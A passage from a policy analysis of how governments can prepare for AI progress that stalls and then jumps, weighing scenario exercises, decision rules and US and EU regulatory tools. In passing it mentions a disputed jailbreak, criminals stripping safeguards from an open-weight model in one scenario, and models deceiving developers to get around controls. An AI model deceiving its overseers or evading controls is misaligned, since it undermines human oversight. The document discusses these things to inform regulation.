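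Reviews also have drawbacks. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, trails the best closed ones by about four months. A compulsory 90-day review of American models would remove most of that lead in the models customers can use, and a 30-day review would remove about a quarter of it. The companies would keep their lead in the laboratory, because they could continue developing new models while the government tested the last one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support review, also concede that a secret test for choosing "trusted partners" lets officials favour some firms over others, and that a voluntary scheme can become a template for a compulsory one.

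Some critics blame the people who raised the alarm. Yann LeCun said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought on the ban with "ridiculous fear mongering". Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited tight controls but thought the government had gone too far. LeCun is right that alarm can produce bad policy, just as neglect can. But Mythos, which had real hacking ability, changed more minds in Washington than years of warnings had. A commentator on CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026) credits Mythos alone for the change.

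The events of 2026 weaken the defence in two ways. Clear evidence arrived early only because Anthropic held its model back and told the government what the model could do. A less careful company might have released it, and officials would have learned of the danger from the attacks. The administration also acted when the evidence was unclear. Three weeks after Trump balked at a voluntary review, his Commerce Department forced two models off the market over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that a government without a settled process would overreact under pressure.

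Governments can also prepare for breakthroughs while they wait to impose rules. LawAI, a research institute, argues that governments should quickly adopt the measures that improve safety with little harm to innovation, so that they can still make good decisions later. It calls this approach "radical optionality". Hiring testers and agreeing on who decides what in an emergency would have placed almost no burden on AI companies in 2025. The case for waiting is a reasonable argument against strict early rules, such as those in some of the bills before Congress, but it does not justify the lack of staff and procedures.

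### Britain's different preparation

Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models in 2023 and kept it running when opinion about AI risk shifted. The institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute, but continued testing. In August 2025, while people in Washington were discussing whether those who predicted AI catastrophe had been wrong, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute later published evaluations of GPT-5.5 and tested Fable's safeguards before its release. American officials considered Britain's arrangements as a possible model when they started planning their own reviews in May 2026, according to Platformer.

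Britain therefore had experienced testers and working relationships with the companies when Mythos appeared, but much less power over the models. The institute had relied on developers' consent, and the leading developers are American. The directive of 12 June applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so its wording covered the British testers who had just finished examining Fable.

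## How to plan when the shape of the curve is unknown

Britain hired its testers without knowing which models they would have to examine, or when. Other governments must also commit money and staff before they know whether AI progress will speed up, stall, or stall and then jump. Officials can use scenario exercises to identify which futures a plan needs to cover, then use simple arithmetic to see how much the plan depends on what they believe about those futures.

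### Four scenario exercises

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, sets out four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For the report, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete. If progress stalls, this length doubles once and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it continues, the length keeps doubling at the present pace, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last.

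None of these rules can produce a jump after a plateau. Hobbs and Docherty's team accept that one path may follow another, but their example is rapid progress until 2027 and then a plateau. Some of their experts expected slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI in later decades. That forecast is consistent with a late jump but doesn't include one.

Britain's scenarios come from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In 2023, officials and more than 70 experts developed the original set. They picked five uncertainties, such as capability and security, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and the experts chose five scenarios from a shortlist of 13. The June 2026 update added a sixth uncertainty, job losses, and rewrote all five scenarios.

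AI progress slows after 2028 in two of these scenarios, with no jump before 2030. But the 2040 outlook for one of them, "Slow Burn", warns that slower progress could leave institutions "surprised" by sudden breakthroughs. Developers would keep looking for new designs, and organisations might or might not use the extra time to prepare. The document also cites METR's finding that by February 2026 AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours. That is three times the longest task AI can manage on the OECD's stalled path, so a plateau starting now would leave much more capable systems in use than that path assumes.

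The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or does not, giving 512 combinations. The team removed the combinations it found implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with comments from 20 experts. This produced five scenarios, which *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes year by year.

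Only one scenario exercise has a plateau followed by a jump in its main story, "The Plateau". A shortage of data and money has stalled progress by late 2026, and one company gambles on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people go on using cheap, familiar AI. In the second ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the new system works reliably over long tasks, and policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later, another company releases a comparable open-weight model. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, transport firms and town councils. Governments ban such open-weight releases in 2028, but the model is already in circulation.

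Even this plateau lasts less than about a year, much too short for a large overhang to build up. The harm comes mainly from weak defences and inattention.

Only the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* assigns probabilities to the different paths AI progress could take. In August 2026, the German institute estimated a 5% chance of a plateau over the next 36 months, a 50% chance of continued progress and a 45% chance of acceleration. It tracks four drivers: new model designs, AI agents, automated AI research and robotics. AI tools gather and interpret news about each driver, and human experts review the results.

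The institute defends the 5% by citing strong progress on all four drivers and more than $600 billion of investment in 2026, and adds that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". Progress on the drivers is good evidence that no plateau has begun, but weaker evidence that none will begin by 2029. The investment argument has also weakened since that autumn's sell-off, when many fund managers began to expect spending cuts. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought a complete halt was plausible. A low figure is defensible, but 5% looks overconfident.

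| Exercise | Scenarios | Probabilities | Plateau followed by a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | 4, to 2030 | None | No, though paths may follow one another |
| Government Office for Science | 5, to 2030 | None | Only as a warning about the 2030s |
| Özcan and colleagues | 5, most with two endings | None | Yes, in one ending |
| appliedAI Institute | 3, over 36 months | 5%, 50%, 45% | No |

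A scenario that ends in 2030 leaves little room for a stall of several years followed by a jump. The appliedAI Institute also treats its three projections as mutually exclusive, so two flat years followed by a breakthrough in the third would not fit neatly into any of them.

The institute recommends 33 measures, 20 of which are worth taking in every projection. But it recommends "rapid intervention mechanisms", meant for unexpected jumps in capability, only for the accelerated projection. A government that came to believe in a plateau would have no reason to build the mechanisms it would need when the plateau ended.

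The exercises also share people. Hobbs and Docherty commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios before writing the OECD's. They also interviewed a member of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the British scenarios. According to the OECD, their paper also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Because of this overlap, the several documents that describe a plateau as plausible are not fully independent sources.

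Sarma and colleagues recommend using such scenarios as defence planners do. Planners look for cases that are plausible, serious and neglected, and they prepare for a war without first agreeing on how probable it is. A plateau followed by a jump meets all three conditions.

### What a quiet year should teach

Suppose an official starts by assigning a 40% chance to fast AI progress, 40% to slow progress, and 20% to a stall followed by a jump. A year then passes with little improvement, which is unlikely if progress is fast and likely in the other two cases.

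| Course of progress | Starting probability | Chance of a quiet year | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 13% |
| Slow | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Plateau, then jump | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 29% |

Following Bayes' rule, the last column divides each product by their total, 0.62. The combined chance of the two dangerous courses, fast progress and a late jump, falls from 60% to 42%, but the chance of a late jump alone rises from 20% to 29%. The official should worry a little less about this year's models and more about a late jump.

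A second quiet year would put the probability of fast progress at 3%, a lasting slowdown at 65%, and a late jump at 32%. More quiet years would barely change the probability of a late jump, which can't exceed a third on this evidence alone. Quiet years make fast progress much less likely, but they can't distinguish a lasting slowdown from a pause because they are equally likely in both cases.

The 0.9 probability of a quiet year in the third case would be lower if the jump might come at any time. With the other numbers unchanged, a quiet year still makes the late jump more likely as long as that probability is above 0.55.

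More specific evidence can help distinguish slow progress from a late jump. Suppose that, after the first quiet year, researchers report a new method that works very well in small experiments. Such a report might have a 50% chance of appearing if progress will be fast or a jump is coming, and a 10% chance if progress will stay slow. The probability of a late jump would then rise from 29% to 54%. This one report would outweigh the quiet year, so a government needs people who read the research as well as the headline scores.

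Forecasters revised their views when progress seemed slower. Sarma and colleagues mention that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved a forecast of artificial general intelligence from about 2027 to about 2030, and they regard such revisions as healthy. A later date gives a government more time to prepare but changes little about what it needs to prepare.

### Waiting or building capacity

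A government can either wait or build capacity now by hiring model testers, arranging access to new models and agreeing who decides what in an emergency. The losses below are invented and include the cost of the policy and the harm from AI.

| | Steady growth | Lasting plateau | Plateau, then jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Building capacity | 15 | 5 | 30 |

Let q be the probability of a lasting plateau, and suppose the other two cases are equally likely. The expected losses are

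waiting: 70 × (1 − q)

capacity: 22.5 × (1 − q) + 5 × q

Waiting is better only if q, the probability of a plateau, is above about 90%. At the appliedAI Institute's figure of 5%, capacity is clearly better on these losses, with an expected loss of 21.6 compared with 66.5 for waiting. If the loss from capacity in a plateau is 20 instead of 5, the threshold for waiting drops to about 70%.

If we treat the official's fast case as steady growth and the slow case as a lasting plateau, the quiet year changes the expected losses only slightly. The expected loss from waiting falls from 36 to about 34, and the expected loss from capacity falls from 14 to about 13.5. The changes are small because the fall in the chance of fast progress almost offsets the rise in the chance of the case with the largest loss.

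This analysis assumes that building capacity substantially reduces losses. If it only reduced the loss under steady growth from 40 to 38, and the loss from a late jump from 100 to 90, waiting would be better once a lasting plateau was 55% likely. If building capacity caused a loss of 20 under a lasting plateau, that threshold would fall to 23%. People who agree about AI may therefore disagree about building capacity because they differ on how competent their government is.

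### Choosing without probabilities

Officials may have no defensible value for q. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains how decision theory applies in this case. The first step is to drop any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Neither option in the table is dominated, since waiting is better in a lasting plateau. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, for which there is no single best rule.

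Minimax regret is a popular rule that selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same future. Across the three futures, waiting has regrets of 25, 0 and 70, and capacity has regrets of 0, 5 and 0. The rule therefore selects capacity, and would until capacity's regret in a plateau exceeded 70. If that regret were 60, the rule would still select capacity, even though an official who thought a lasting plateau 50% likely would have a lower expected loss by waiting.

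Climate researchers have applied the rule on a larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), they built 100 climate-economy models from published components, worked out policies from them, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Nobody has 100 tested models of AI progress, so anyone planning for AI has to rely largely on judgement to list the possible futures.

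A serious weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends on which scenarios are listed. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain that public bodies like the rule because it is cautious and avoids arbitrary probabilities, but warn that it often replaces them with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Suppose building capacity has a regret of 30 in a plateau. If the list contains only steady growth and a lasting plateau, waiting wins because its largest regret is 25, compared with 30 for building capacity. Adding a plateau followed by a jump raises the largest regret from waiting to 70, and building capacity wins. Most of the published exercises leave that future out of their main scenarios, so a ministry that copied its list from them could end up choosing to wait.

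Anderson and Zachary also show that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the plateau cost is again 20 and a lobby proposes a huge subsidy for today's AI. The subsidy would bring a gain of 55 in a lasting plateau, a loss of 50 under steady growth and a loss of 200 in a plateau followed by a jump. The rule rejects it because its largest regret is 170. But the subsidy raises the best possible result in a lasting plateau, which increases the largest regret from capacity to 75, while the largest regret from waiting is still 70. The rule therefore switches from capacity to waiting, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

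A planner can avoid both precise probabilities and this trap by asking how much people need to agree on. With the original losses, capacity reduces the loss by at least 25 in any future other than a lasting plateau, and increases it by 5 in a plateau. So capacity has the lower expected loss whenever a lasting plateau is less than about 83% likely, however the remaining probability is divided. Officials who accept these losses and agree that a lasting plateau is less likely than that don't need to agree on the other probabilities.

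### The value of keeping options open

When a decision is hard to reverse, it can be better to delay it and learn more first. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value." But a government that only waits may later have no staff who can use what it has learned. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this point about companies adopting AI. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about its own operations. Running a small pilot lets it build skills before it makes the larger decision.

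The same reasoning applies to licensing AI models. Suppose a jump has a 30% chance of happening and would cause harm of 100. A strict licensing system costs 40 and, if it is in place before the jump, reduces the harm to 20. A government could instead spend 5 on capacity and introduce licensing only when it saw signs of a jump. Because the system would start late, it would reduce the harm only to 35.

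| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 40 + 0.3 × 20 | 46 |
| Doing nothing | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Capacity now, licensing if needed | 5 + 0.3 × (40 + 35) | 27.5 |

Investing in capacity is the best option by a small margin. If the government were so slow that the harm stayed above about 43, doing nothing would be better. If a jump were more than about 64% likely, licensing at once would be best.

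An option must also be usable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites three conditions from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make at that point. A testing institute fails the first condition if its government has no power to act on its findings, and the third if nobody has agreed which findings would call for action. The lack of such an agreement was part of the trouble in Washington in June 2026.

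How long to wait before acting depends on how quickly planners learn. In an exercise from the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner must decide whether to cut emissions now or first get a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Waiting can be best when the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could arrive fast. An AI plateau resembles the second case, because years of little progress are weak evidence about whether a jump is coming, and the jump itself could take only months.

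Some policies can wait until effects are visible, as long as the means of carrying them out already exist. Sarma and colleagues suggest using actual job losses and wage changes to decide when to help displaced workers. They add that retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. A government could set up these programmes during a plateau and decide later how much to spend on them.

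### The case against preparing too early

Early rules can target the wrong technology. In "Slow Burn", developers may end the slowdown with designs that depend less on scale. A rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model might then burden large, familiar systems and miss a small, dangerous one. Changing the rule could take longer than the jump in capabilities.

Rules can also protect the companies that already lead the market. A fixed compliance cost of $2 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only about 0.003% of Anthropic's, at its sales in the third quarter of 2026. Large companies may not mind a rule that keeps new rivals out. Such a rule could be especially harmful after a plateau, since the next method might come from a newcomer.

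Sarma and colleagues add that safeguards can hinder open-source development and limit the defensive use of AI. They also note that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. A disaster without safeguards would be obvious, so officials may give these less visible losses too little weight.

The two endings of "The Plateau" share the same events until mid-2027, so nobody at the start of that year could have known which was coming. A ban on powerful open-weight models at that point would probably have prevented most of the attacks in the second ending. In the first ending, where those attacks never happen, it would have restricted the cheap, adaptable models that bring AI to ordinary users. Better cyber defences would have been useful in both endings.

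These objections apply mainly to strict rules. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, model evaluation, trend tracking and international forums among the investments that stay useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different method. But they warn that comparing cheap preparation with a huge disaster can justify almost any amount of spending.

A yearly test can limit what the government spends on capacity. If capacity costs 5 a year and would save 70 in a jump, it is worth funding for another year when the chance of a jump that year is above about 7%, leaving aside any other benefits. If the chance is 3%, the government should find a version that costs about 2. Money already spent should not affect the decision, and a long plateau is no reason to close the institute unless it has also made a jump less likely.

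The saving of 70 may shrink as the plateau goes on, because what testers know about language models may not apply to a new method. Part of the budget would have to fund research on rival designs and practice with unfamiliar systems, even while these still perform worse than the models in common use.

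## Which rules still work after a plateau and a jump

Testers need legal powers as well as staff, and lawmakers tend to write those powers with one pace of progress in mind. One way to compare rules is to test each against three futures. With steady growth, the best models keep gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a lasting plateau, they gain 2 points a year indefinitely. In a plateau followed by a jump, they gain 2 points a year for five years, and then a new method adds 42 points within a few months, equal to three years of progress at today's pace.

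The EU's AI Act is already in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests models | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets binding safety standards and allows limits on the pace of development |
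| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

None of them is close to becoming law. SAFE is a discussion draft, and Schiff introduced MONITOR only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again.

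### Compute thresholds

Under a compute threshold, duties apply to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Its main advantage is that a company knows before training starts how much computing it will use, whereas it learns what the model can do only afterwards.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The July version of FRONTIER set the threshold at 10^26, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure.

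When training compute grows steadily, a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a company whose largest run takes 10^24 operations today will pass the EU's threshold in about 17 months and the American one in under three years, though it may still be far behind the leaders. FRONTIER's sponsors seem to have expected this, since the July version let the regulator raise the threshold, but their summary mentions no power to lower it.

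The regulator would need that power during a plateau. If algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, Gundlach's lower estimate, a company could match a 10^26 model with about 10^25 operations after five years. Models as good at hacking as the regulated ones would fall outside American law. A new method with a hundredfold gain would cut the requirement to 10^24 operations at once, below both thresholds. The largest companies would probably still exceed the threshold, because they would use the method on all their chips. But companies behind them and newcomers could match today's best models without taking on any duties.

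DeepSeek has already shown that a highly capable model can fall below the EU's training-compute threshold. Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per active parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3 with relatively little further training, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

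Even without a jump, the American threshold of 10^26 operations misses some important models. Faisal reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The emergency orders in the July version of FRONTIER apply only to models above the threshold, so they could not have stopped the models below it.

European law is better suited to efficient models. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, although the European Parliament and member states then have at least three months to object. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. Designation would work after a jump if somebody noticed the model in time.

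A law can also base its thresholds on money. The July version of FRONTIER reserved its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. That test still covers an established company that changes its method, but not a small company that makes the breakthrough.

### Start dates and long phase-ins

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

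Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The SAFE AI Act also has a long delay. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. They consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. With steady growth, the best models would gain 21 points in those 18 months, nearly as much as they gained between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

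The delay would do no harm in a lasting plateau, and the regulator could use it to recruit staff and write standards. If the plateau started soon after the law passed and lasted five years, the staff and standards would be ready before the jump. The risks are that the jump comes within the first 18 months or that lawmakers use the quiet to postpone the rules again. The Commission proposed its delay because technical standards were not ready, even though AI was improving quickly. Companies asking for more time would have a better argument in a plateau.

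If evaluators are among the delayed measures, SAFE would also give the government power to halt models before those evaluators had started work and could tell it when to do so. Officials might have to rely on rumours or the companies' own accounts. It would be better to start with less demanding duties, such as incident reports and access for government testers, and add the more demanding ones once standards exist.

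### Trigger rules

A trigger rule takes effect when somebody observes a stated capability or event. Under the European Commission's 2025 proposal, for example, duties for high-risk uses would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, with dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible start. The European Parliament and the member states both favoured fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around.

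A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a specified capability suits a plateau followed by a jump, because it can stay inactive for years and then apply without a new vote. It also costs companies little while it is inactive, so they have less reason to lobby against it.

Whether a rule still works depends largely on what triggers it. Suppose a rule requires strict testing whenever a model scores 14 points above the trend. Steady growth might never trigger it, however dangerous models became, because the trend would rise with them. A fixed level, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, avoids this problem. Steady growth eventually reaches that level and a jump may reach it at once, while a plateau that starts below it never does.

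False alarms are another problem. Suppose the trigger is the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for new record-holders, which a model should exceed by chance about 5% of the time. If ten models set records in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Requiring a second, independent measure to agree would cut that chance to about 2.5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because capability measures tend to share flaws.

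It also matters who runs the test, because a company has little reason to look hard for a result that will bring it more rules. A test written for language models may miss what a new kind of system can do. An event can serve as a second trigger. The July version of FRONTIER required a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

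### Approval before release

MONITOR would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were discussing a narrower power in September. Under this proposal, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

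An approval requirement, like the tests that companies run before a release, still works well after a jump, but it needs many skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Suppose CAISI can review 24 models a year. During a plateau, companies submit only six a year, and Congress cuts CAISI's budget to match. Then a new method arrives and companies submit 24 models in three months. CAISI finishes one or two of them in that time and needs almost four more years for the rest. Officials then have to choose between approving models they have barely examined and holding back safe ones for years.

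Private verification organisations might survive a plateau better, since the law would require companies to keep hiring them regardless of what Congress spent. But they would depend on the companies they assess. FRONTIER's July version tried to limit that problem by having Congress's audit office report every year on the verifiers' independence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could test models faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That argument is persuasive as long as the government keeps its testers, which is the hardest thing to guarantee in a plateau.

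Approval before release can also come too late, because a company may already have used the new model in its own research. SAFE addresses this by also requiring tests before internal use. Independent monitors inside AI companies could also help, an idea Schiff (2026) praised in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so a company could dispute how much of its internal work the Act covers.

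### Limits on the speed of progress

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

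Suppose CAISI limited each company to 14 points of progress a year. The limit would have little effect during steady growth and none during a plateau. Its effect after the jump would depend on whether companies could carry over unused points. Five years at 2 points a year would leave 60 points unused, enough to allow the entire 42-point jump at once. If unused points expired every year, a company would have to spread the jump over three years.

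Even then the limit would be hard to apply, because developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be. They might train one, find that it exceeds the limit, and have to lock it away. Computing power is easier to measure in advance, but a cap on it would do little to restrain a method that needed a hundredth as much.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that a California bill would impose from 1 April 2027, less than four months after its introduction. They would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The first would cap the share of a company's computing that it may use for frontier research, including training. The second would make a company wait for a set period after it last changed a frontier model before using that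 model to automate its research. The company could still sell access to the model during that period.

The cap on research computing is well suited to a sudden jump, because the jump would have to rely on chips already installed. Suppose a company uses 40% of its computing for research and the cap is 50%. After a breakthrough, it could expand its research computing by only a quarter, rather than to 2.5 times the original amount. The cap would limit growth less during the plateau, because the computing allowed for research would still grow as chips became cheaper.

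During a plateau, companies would lose almost nothing by observing the waiting period, because each new model would be barely better than the last. After a jump, the waiting period would prevent a company from immediately using its new model to build the next one.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want AI development to slow down, and they advised one of its co-sponsors. Foreign competition weakens their case. Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a limit on American companies alone could erase those companies' lead before it improved safety much.

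### Incident reports and emergency orders

Incident reporting is cheap and works in all three futures, but it gives little warning of a jump. The July version of FRONTIER required developers to report the theft of a model, loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally.

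During a plateau, regulators would learn from incident reports how familiar systems fail, and would get practice in responding. After a jump, the first report might describe a disaster. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A widely used system that made 1,000 harmful errors a day could make 15,000 before the 15-day deadline. Requiring developers to report unexpected gains in capability, before any harm occurs, would give officials more time.

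Emergency orders do not need a forecast, because officials use them only when a danger appears. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The secretary would have had to give reasons and, if the developer asked, defend them at a hearing. Federal officials would have had no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would have ruled out the improvised use of export controls seen in June.

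These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they may not give a government enough time after a jump. The two orders together last 135 days, whereas the same bill allowed the regulator 180 days to write its basic rules. If a new method made the basic rules useless, the secretary would have to renew the order at least once while officials wrote new rules.

An order also works only if the company can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). After a long plateau, slowing a system down could be more useful than shutting it off, since hospitals and banks might depend on it. The developer can do neither to copies that people have already downloaded.

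Liability rules also don't depend on a forecast. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The threat of a lawsuit may encourage developers to be careful however AI progresses, but it deters them less if the harm would exceed everything the company owns.

### Review and expiry clauses

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a rule and clears away rules that have become pointless. That is useful if AI progress is steady or stays on a plateau. If a jump follows the plateau, the rule may have expired by then, because few politicians will spend effort renewing it after several quiet years.

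Suppose the chance of a jump is 10% each year until one happens. The chance of a jump is then 27% within three years and 65% within ten. A rule that lapses after three years would therefore be in force for about two-fifths of the jumps that happen within ten years.

Expiry has the opposite effect on a clause that prevents regulation. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Once the ban ended, states would be able to regulate model development again, even if federal lawmakers had lost interest.

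FRONTIER's July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on frontier safety, but none of the three bills of late 2026 overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies dislike following several sets of rules, but the overlap is a safeguard during a plateau because one state may keep its testers after the federal government has dismissed its own.

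California lawmakers have also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If such a moratorium ended on a fixed date, most of it could pass during a plateau, when there would be little self-improvement to stop.

A regular review with no automatic expiry avoids this problem. Under SB 53, California's technology department will advise the legislature each year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. If nobody acts, the law stays in force, but its mistakes also remain uncorrected.

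### Expert staff with access to models

Leicht argues that the possibility of plateaus makes narrow rules unlikely to succeed, and that governments should instead give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow AI research closely. Regulators could then recognise a new method, estimate how fast it might improve and identify its dangers. Leicht thinks no fixed framework written today could do that as well. Leicht also wants independent research groups, charities and testing companies to support the government's staff.

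The argument is strongest for technical details such as the compute thresholds, because a sensible number can quickly go out of date and staff can notice long before a legislature does.

But staff without legal powers can only give advice, and in June the government had to rely on export law to suspend Claude Fable 5. Companies can also stop cooperating with testers who have no legal right of access, and they would have more reason to during a plateau, when secrecy would matter more.

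Money is an equally serious problem. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and begun to give it a basis in statute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic earned about $100 million every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. If 15% of CAISI's staff left every year and a hiring freeze kept it from replacing them, 44% would remain after five years. The people whose skills were most in demand elsewhere might well leave first.

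This objection does not defeat Leicht's proposal, but it means capacity needs some fixed law to support it. Powers last longest when they do not mention a particular technology. Examples include a right to inspect models in internal use, a duty to report incidents and a power to issue short emergency orders. A fee on large developers, set in law for several years at a time, could protect the budget from annual cuts. Staff could then revise thresholds and tests as methods changed.

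The table assumes that the government keeps enough staff to operate each tool.

| Tool | Steady growth | Lasting plateau | Plateau, then jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Covers ever more companies | Capable models slip below it as algorithms improve | Misses efficient newcomers unless regulators can designate them |
| Fixed start date or long phase-in | Takes effect late | Harmless | Works only if the jump comes after the start date |
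| Trigger rule | Works with a fixed level, but not with a rising trend | Dormant and cheap | Fast, if the test suits the new method |
| Approval before release | Strong but slow | Little to review | Strong, apart from queues and internal use |
| Limit on speed | Can slow the leaders | Little effect | Strong, if companies can't save up unused progress |
| Incident reporting | Regular evidence | Cheap practice | Useful, but may come after the harm |
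| Emergency order | A backstop | Unused | Strong for a few months, if the law covers the model |
| Expiry date | Forces a fresh look | Removes unneeded rules | May end the rule before the jump |
| Expert staff with access | Useful | At risk of cuts | Needed to make the other tools work |
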